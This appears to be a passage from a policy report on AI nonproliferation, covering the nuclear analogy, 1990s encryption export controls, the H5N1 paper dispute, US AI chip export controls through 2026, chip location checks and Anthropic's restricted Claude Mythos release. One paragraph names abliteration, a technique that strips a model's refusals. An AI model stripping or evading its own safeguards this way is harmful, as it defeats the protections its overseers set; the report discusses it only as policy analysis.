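Nuclear thresholds also have the advantage of staying fixed. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for enriched uranium since 1980, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. Toner illustrates how AI differs by imagining a bomb that needs less and less uranium. If the 25-kilogram threshold had shrunk by a factor of three each year, the lowest rate of improvement considered in the previous section, it would have been about 100 grams after five years. An inspectorate with a fixed budget could not have kept up, so the nuclear model suits frontier controls better than fixed-capability ones.

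AI is already used throughout the economy and private companies lead its development, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and states ran the early nuclear programmes. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore expect that controlling AI's supply chain would disrupt industry more than nuclear controls did. An AI version of the NPT's bargain would offer countries more, because almost all of them could use access to advanced AI. But it would repeat the problem of India's reactor on a larger scale, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking ability suggests.

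AI Frontiers adds that a single old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, further weapons add little, but they see no obvious level at which more AI ability would stop being worth having. That makes it harder for two leading rivals to agree to stop. Gradual value also means that a small breach of an AI regime matters less than a first bomb does. This helps little with biological weapons, because a single AI model could get a group past the last obstacle to building one.

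Some critics would replace the nuclear model. AI Frontiers argues for standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These suit companies that want to sell safe products abroad, but they would not restrain a criminal who has downloaded a model. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that nuclear-style inspections are no longer sufficient once capable models run on local hardware. It suggests taxing developers according to how much their models could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and imposing tariffs on countries that fail to take precautions. A tax could give a developer a reason to restrict its most dangerous model before release. However, Pan and Cheng concede that the risk is poorly understood and may be impossible to quantify precisely, which would make the tax hard to set.

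Defenders of the analogy mostly defend only part of it. Zaidi and Dafoe study the 1940s to learn how governments behave when a powerful technology appears, not to find an institution to copy, and they warn that the period is a single case. They find it encouraging that US officials seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, finds similar encouragement in the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the two superpowers accepted limits on their missiles.

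Trager goes further and proposes a nonproliferation regime modelled on the nuclear one, but only for lethal autonomous weapons, such as large swarms of armed drones. A few powerful states would keep the technology, and other states would receive security guarantees for doing without it. He expects the few to enforce the rules because they would want to preserve their special status. The plan is more plausible for drone swarms, which require factories, than for software, which he acknowledges is easily copied. It also depends on those who have the technology wanting to keep it to themselves. No nuclear power has ever made its bombs publicly available, but several of the companies closest to the AI frontier release their model weights to win customers, and their governments have so far allowed it.

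## Attempts to restrict research: encryption code and bird flu papers

The nuclear regime controls material because governments could not keep the knowledge behind the bomb secret for long. The US government has also tried to control knowledge. In the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption software, and in 2011 it asked two scientific journals to leave out the methods of bird flu experiments. Neither attempt stopped the information from spreading. Officials had more success controlling commercial products and research funding.

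### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was almost entirely a military technology until the 1970s, when academics began publishing research on it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted legal power over such research but never got it. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law, but the talk went ahead.

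Products were easier to control. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that the government classed encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a separate licence that named the customer. Officials could refuse the licence even if the customer could easily buy something similar elsewhere. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules.

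In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick export approval for some software with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computer 65,536 times as long, or about 5,500 years. The government did not generally allow 56-bit exports until September 1998, and by then customers wanted 128 bits.

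The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and producing a stronger version just for Americans was expensive. Many Americans therefore got products designed to meet the export limit.

### PGP and the Bernstein ruling

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. Export rules issued in 1996 exempted printed source code but not the same text on a disk.

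Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. When he asked to publish an encryption method he had invented, the State Department told him he would need a licence for his academic paper as well as for the code. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges found that the rules violated the constitutional right to free speech. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules made people get permission before publishing, gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and offered no appeal to a court. The dissenting judge replied that the basic function of such code is to control computers.

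The ruling never became a binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges and then dropped the case when the government changed the rules. A 1997 lower-court decision in Bernstein's favour remains the leading case on encryption and free speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)*.

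The appeal judges' reasoning would probably protect a paper about a training method better than it would protect model weights. They stressed that people write source code for other people to read. Model weights are a list of several hundred billion numbers, which nobody can read.

### Why the encryption controls ended

In January 2000 the US government largely stopped using key length to decide which encryption products companies could export. They could sell mass-market products abroad after a single review, and anyone could post open-source encryption online after notifying the government. Officials kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments.

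The controls failed partly because encryption was available from abroad. *International Cryptography* (Schneier, 1999) cited studies that had found hundreds of encryption products made outside the United States. The internet made programs trivial to copy, and open-source software had no single manufacturer for officials to hold responsible. If an American program left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. Online shopping and banking gave businesses a strong reason to want good encryption. The government also feared that the Supreme Court would strike the controls down.

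Diffie and Landau nevertheless conclude that the policy worked for 40 of its 50 years. Private demand for encryption was low for most of that time, which made the policy easier to maintain. The delay mainly benefited American intelligence agencies, since fewer of the messages they intercepted were encrypted. Unlike Toner's adaptation buffer, it did not give the public time to prepare for a danger, because encryption is mostly defensive and the controls kept it from the people who needed protection. Controls on AI hacking tools could have the same effect unless defenders get access first.

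### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though mild cases may have gone uncounted. It did not spread easily between people, and the teams wanted to learn whether it could evolve to do so. Critics feared that someone would use the papers to make a weapon, or that the altered virus would escape from a laboratory.

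The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as a non-binding request, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). Both journals agreed, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

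The government never found a way to do this. Ken Berns, a board member, said that there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and that no agency would take on the job (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. The board reversed its position at the end of March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The board's official explanation was that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains (NSABB 2012).

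The request delayed the papers by a few months. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the authors, their colleagues and the journals already had the information. Holtcamp notes that controlling the spread of a paper is virtually impossible once someone has written it.

### Control through funders

The government then moved its reviews to an earlier stage. A policy issued in March 2012 required federal agencies to check for dangerous projects among those they were funding or considering. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding experiments that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The health department lifted its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a review procedure (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

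A funder can act before there is any dangerous knowledge to leak. It can also turn down a project without forbidding anyone to speak, which avoids most of the legal trouble in Bernstein's case. Funding even gave the US government some influence abroad. The government could not classify a Dutch laboratory's results, but NIH had helped pay for Fouchier's work and could refuse to pay for more.

Funders can control only the research they fund, and they have to recognise which projects are dangerous. The health department reviewed just four proposals in the seven years after the pause. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of another and rejected one. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either many of these respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy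 was missing most of the research.

The US government tightened the rules again in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) rules out federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding for up to five years, and institutions must also monitor some research that receives no federal money, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

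### What is restricted in AI research now

The July 2026 policy affects AI research only slightly. Wain-Hobson notes that it generally allows work done purely on computers unless a restricted foreign institution is involved, though the policy applies if that work leads someone to make a dangerous organism. The White House will also set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Controls imposed through public funders would do little to restrict frontier AI research, because private companies pay for most of it.

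Most of the secrecy in AI research is the companies' own choice. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data, compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Other leading developers of closed models also withhold many of their methods. But a company can change its mind, and some competitors, such as Moonshot, publish much more.

The US Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, generally do not apply to information that anyone can get from a journal, an open conference or a public website. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers intend to publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A company's secret training method does not qualify, so the company may need a licence to share it with a foreign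 firm if the method is on a control list or the firm is under restrictions. The company can usually avoid this requirement by publishing the method. In the 1990s, the government treated encryption software more strictly, denying it several exceptions that applied to other software.

No American rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to stop researchers from publishing ordinary AI training methods. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, see early signs of government control in Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and in rumours of licensing for AI companies. Neither is a ban on publishing research.

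### How research weakens limits on compute

A fixed limit on compute becomes looser every year as training methods improve. Suppose an agreement bans training runs that use more than 90,000 chips, and better methods make training three times as efficient each year, the lowest of the rates considered earlier. A model that originally needed 90,000 chips would need only 10,000 after two years and about 1,100 after four. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller clusters.

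Restrictions on research could help even if they only slowed this progress. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3, the same model would need about 17,800 chips after four years, rather than 1,100. The larger cluster would be much harder to hide.

### Arguments for and against restricting AI research

Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could undo an AI nonproliferation regime. They conclude that governments should put their effort into defences instead. A supporter of a regime could conclude that it should cover research too, because nobody can take back a breakthrough after publication.

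Supporters can also point to Scher's estimate that perhaps only tens of thousands of people could advance frontier AI. Many of them work for companies that already restrict what they publish, so a rule to keep certain methods secret would change little for those companies. It would burden university researchers and open-weight developers more, since they depend on publishing, and it would not apply to scientists in countries outside the agreement.

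It would be hard to decide which AI research to restrict. In biology, dangerous projects are a small minority. Holtcamp cites a review of 3,444 NIH progress reports in which the first screening flagged only 2.9 per cent as having potential for misuse. But almost everyone who trains AI models wants to use less compute, so a rule against efficiency research would cover much of the field, including work by people who just want a cheaper translation program. A narrower rule might require approval only for large experiments, which would leave most university research alone but miss ideas that need only a few chips.

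Restrictions could also hold back safety research, because the same finding often helps both attackers and defenders. Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, grew out of research into how models represent refusal, and that research could also help developers build safeguards that are harder to remove. Efficient training also lets safety researchers outside the big companies build their own test models, as *Deep Ignorance* did. An agreement could exempt safety research, but developers would then have a reason to describe other work as safety research, and reviewers would often struggle to tell the difference.

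Secrecy might also make governments more fearful. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), the philosopher Alex John London argues that states may abandon nonproliferation if they believe AI has given their rivals new weapons, even if it hasn't. He recommends rigorous testing and peer review before anyone publicises claims about what a model can do. Governments could get some of this benefit and still restrict research by publishing test results but not training methods.

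Kapoor and Narayanan object that controls tend to grow. They suggest that governments that begin by restricting open-weight models may go on to require approval for every release or limit where researchers can travel. The encryption case only partly supports this. The government did try to extend its control in 1993 by proposing an encryption standard with built-in access for officials, but few people adopted it, and the government later loosened its export rules. Loosening them took most of a decade, however, and happened under pressure from a large industry that wanted to sell encryption. AI researchers might not have such powerful allies if the leading companies preferred secrecy.

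AI systems that do research weaken the argument that only a few people need watching. A developer can add researchers by running more copies of a model, and limits on hiring, travel or publication would not affect the copies. But each copy needs chips, and inspectors in a monitored data centre could check the logs of its experiments, whereas they cannot check what a human researcher is thinking. That would help only while models capable of such work stay in data centres that inspectors can reach. If an open-weight model could do the research well, anyone with enough chips could do it in private, so restrictions would have to be in force before the model's release.

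## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, companies have needed the US government's permission to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest thing to an AI nonproliferation regime now in force, although the US runs them alone and aims them mainly at China. They have made it harder for Chinese companies to build very large clusters of AI chips, but they do little to stop anyone from running a model whose weights are already public.

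### The firms that make advanced chips

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips used outside China, and AMD is its main American competitor. Neither owns a chip factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*) and most other advanced AI chips. It prints them with ASML's lithography machines and processes the silicon with tools from a few other companies, including Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

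A country that wanted to make its own chips would have to replace nearly all of these suppliers. The United States can control many of them through its foreign direct product rules, which extend American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Advanced chip factories all use some American tools or software, so TSMC has to comply. The US government still needs its allies' help to control exports of chipmaking equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023.

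### How a chip is classed as controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export control rules. Its October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits, so the company made a version for China, the A800, that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. This was legal, and Nvidia also sold a slowed version of the newer H100 in China as the H800.

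BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. BIS said the new rules reinforced its effort to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Since then, a chip's classification has depended mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

BIS also divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres to get its performance density. This stops a company from avoiding the rule by selling several small chips instead of a big one. The 2023 rule had two levels of control:

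| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | any |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The rule did not cover the H20 because its TPP was 32 points too low for one lower-level test and its density was just under the limit of the other. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 15,824, which is well over the higher limit.

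The formula leaves out memory, which matters because a chip running a large model spends much of its time fetching weights from it. Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, so the H20 runs models better than its TPP suggests. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training more than use.

BIS tightened the controls on manufacturing in the winter of 2024–25. Its December 2024 package restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. By then, analysts had found a part made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, which had been under American sanctions for years. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required factories to presume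 that an advanced chip was controlled unless a trusted company had designed it or they could show otherwise.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. The rest had a quota, generally 790 million TPP per country up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and data centre companies that met American security standards could apply to buy more.

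The rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. The rule exempted open weights, like other published information, and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. This made it a frontier control in Toner's sense, with a limit that would have risen whenever any developer, including a Chinese one, released a stronger open-weight model.

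Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and offend the dozens of countries in the middle tier. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. That also removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary. The control had never restricted anyone. (The June 2026 order on access to particular models was a separate measure.)

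The Diffusion Rule was the closest the United States came to a general nonproliferation system for compute. It would have limited how many chips most countries (its middle tier) could accumulate, whether or not anyone suspected them of helping China. Friendly governments resented this, because they wanted data centres for their own economies. Unlike the non-nuclear members of the NPT, the middle-tier countries had not agreed to accept limits in exchange for benefits.

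### Licensed sales to China

In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, or nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS followed in January 2026 with a rule that replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

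- sales could not reduce the supply for American customers
- shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States
- buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening
- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips
- the chips had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25 per cent tariff.

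*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described H200 deliveries to China as negligible in July, although more buyers had licences by then. Sales rose in the following quarter, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports.

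The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with the sales of $2.4 billion, which would pay for only 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips in other quarters or not yet counted them as revenue, or the estimate may be too high.

Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China and did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and that Trump never agreed to sales of Blackwell, the generation in between. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped. So in late 2026 the Chinese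 government was limiting H200 imports at least as much as the American government was.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also rent time on advanced chips in another country instead of importing them. For years BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

BIS (2026) says its rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies that are based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or have a parent company there. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Linked data centres count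 together towards the limit, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs a licence to start using existing chips for such customers. Operators that already provide them with significant computing have 90 days to get one. If a data centre will not identify its customers and their owners, the exporter must presume that it serves such customers. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

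Alongside this, BIS added licence requirements for several countries through which it thinks chips might reach China. The main rules in early December 2026 were:

| Destination or use | Requirement |
|---|---|
| China | Licence, with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, except for American-owned recipients if the supplier reports monthly |
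| United Arab Emirates | Licence, except for preapproved companies |
| Data centres anywhere that serve Chinese companies | Licence above 12 million TPP |

BIS may lack the legal authority to enforce all of these restrictions. WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but Congress has not passed it. The firm also calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have allowed small orders of more than twice that amount without a licence.

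Nobody has published a reliable total for how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, which would imply that Chinese companies rent a very large amount. But this is a forecast of lost sales, not a measurement of Chinese use. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

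### Smuggling

Some companies break the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the center extrapolated from deals that became public, and nobody knows what share of the total those represent.

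Court cases give more information about how chips are smuggled than about how many. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes allegations that smugglers set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. Dummy servers might deceive an inspector who only counted machines, much as dummy fuel assemblies could deceive a nuclear inspector.

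The same article reports that in another case three people allegedly plotted to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. That is about $283,000 per chip, which is closer to the price of a server holding eight of them. If the prosecutors meant servers, the case involved 4,800 chips. Ambiguities like this make it hard to estimate a national total from reported cases.

Legal purchases by front companies are harder to detect than false labels. The US government has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, over possible violations of export law. Some Southeast Asian governments have started to collect their own information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

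### Checking a chip's location

A chip could help to show where it is. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies each one. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the landmark measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

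maximum distance = speed of signal × delay ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives the reply after 6 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to 600 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make a chip in Shenzhen seem to be in Singapore unless someone had copied the key to a device in Singapore.

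Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so a chip may seem farther away than it is even when nobody is trying to disguise its location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine delays from several landmarks to narrow down the position, but the result is still approximate. A 6-millisecond delay measured from Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, could not rule out southern China, so landmarks have to be close to the data centres being checked.

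The technology is fairly mature. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version. Manufacturers could add the check to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that controls a device. Its security is less certain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of tracking as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is probably too weak. A smuggler might therefore be able to reinstall a version without the check.

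Location checks also do not disable a smuggled chip. Current methods only report whether a processor is inside its permitted region and leave enforcement to others, according to *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a separate security chip that could disable the processor. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip from the internet, so a missing reply has to count as a warning. But the checks would make dummy servers much less useful, because a dummy has no key to sign a reply with.

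### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require such a mechanism on exported AI chips. The June 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) allows signal-delay checks, regular inspections, or statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The department would have one year to impose the requirement and could vary the method by region. It could also waive the requirement if foreign chips without such mechanisms were taking too much business from American ones.

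The bill specifies that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs hardware changes. This makes the law quicker and cheaper to apply but leaves out the strongest protections against tampering. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman, who has no legal background, also compares the bill with the May 2025 version, which gave the department only 180 days. The later bill makes a full record of chip locations optional. Such a record could help both American customs officers and a future treaty's chip register.

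The industry has disagreed about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, though he had nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its processors are, which supports Foster's account.

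The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. On that date Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, along with two others:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. That could also give the November rule a firmer legal basis.
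- The MATCH Act would tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply American controls to foreign companies such as ASML.

If the defence bill passes in December and the Commerce Department uses the full year, location checks will become compulsory in December 2027, more than five years after the first chip rule.

### Did the controls slow China or help its chipmakers?

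In the best-known estimate of computing power by country, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. Epoch's data came mostly from public reports and covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Chinese owners publish less than they used to, so China's share may be higher. The estimate also counts machines by location, which leaves out Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and it predates the H200 licences.

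One would expect a fivefold gap if the controls worked, but American companies also spent far more on data centres, and China would probably have been behind anyway. Statements by Chinese developers are more direct evidence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. DeepSeek trained its V3 model that year on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. Its success is evidence that this loophole, which lasted one year, was valuable to China, and that a developer can achieve a lot with relatively few chips.

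Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former member of Congress, compares them with the 1998 restrictions on American satellites, which he voted for. Foreign manufacturers responded to those restrictions by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as such. He reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

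The column does not give a source for the Huawei figures, which count chips without regard to quality. If the average Huawei processor had half the performance of an H100, 572,000 of them would equal 286,000 H100s. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong would then provide about twice as much computing as Huawei shipped in those six months. The shipment figures also do not measure how many chips China can make without foreign help, since Huawei has used parts from TSMC in the past.

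China's refusal of the H200 makes the argument harder to settle. The Chinese government kept most of the chips out, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. If American restrictions had created the demand for Huawei's chips, one might expect the offer of better American ones to reduce it. A supporter of the controls can conclude that China was determined to become self-sufficient in any case. An opponent can reply that this determination came from the United States having already cut China off once and the risk that it might do so again. China's drive for its own chip industry began well before 2022, but the controls very likely made it more urgent.

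Both sides can be partly right, because the controls on chips and the controls on equipment have different effects. Chinese customers buy more from Huawei because they cannot get Nvidia's best chips, but Huawei's suppliers produce fewer and worse chips because they cannot get ASML's best machines. The controls slow China overall as long as the loss of imports is greater than the gain in domestic production. The equipment restrictions are therefore probably more important in the long run. They still allow a good deal of trade, and ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year.

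The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. AISI and CAISI estimated that the strongest Chinese open-weight models were four to eight months behind the American frontier in 2026, despite the apparent gap in computing power. The lag might have been shorter or nonexistent without the controls, but no one can measure what would have happened.

### Large clusters and released models

The chip controls are much better at restricting training than use. A company limited to the November 2026 threshold of about 750 H100s cannot train a frontier model in any useful time. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount of training at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model's weights. A cluster of 50,000 could do it in two months.

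A criminal gang with 750 H100s could easily run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's weights fit on 18 H100s, so 750 could hold 41 copies. No US rule limits how many chips a gang in an unrestricted country may use, and a threshold of 18 chips would also cover ordinary businesses and universities.

The controls can still delay a dangerous capability indirectly. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have trouble getting chips. If those companies take longer to match a new closed model, everyone who downloads their models waits longer too. The delay is smaller for models that need no large new training run, such as GLM-5.3 and most biological models.

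The US government could introduce the first rule quickly because it already had the legal powers and did not need China's consent. It needed another year to close the loophole that allowed exports of the A800 and H800, and four years to cover rented chips. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months and reversed itself twice on the H20. Buyers and allied governments could not base plans on such a policy, and China had good reason to treat access to American chips as temporary. China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures against the November rule.

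## Limiting access to Claude Mythos, and the US export order of June 2026

The chip controls do not restrict who may use a finished model. In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict this by requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. It was the first known use of American export law on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review. Anthropic had been voluntarily limiting access to its best hacking model since April.

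### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The company said the model had found vulnerabilities in every major browser and operating system, and that attackers would exploit a general release. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026).

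Glasswing was an attempt to use what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. The partners could use the model but did not receive its weights, so Anthropic could withdraw access at any time.

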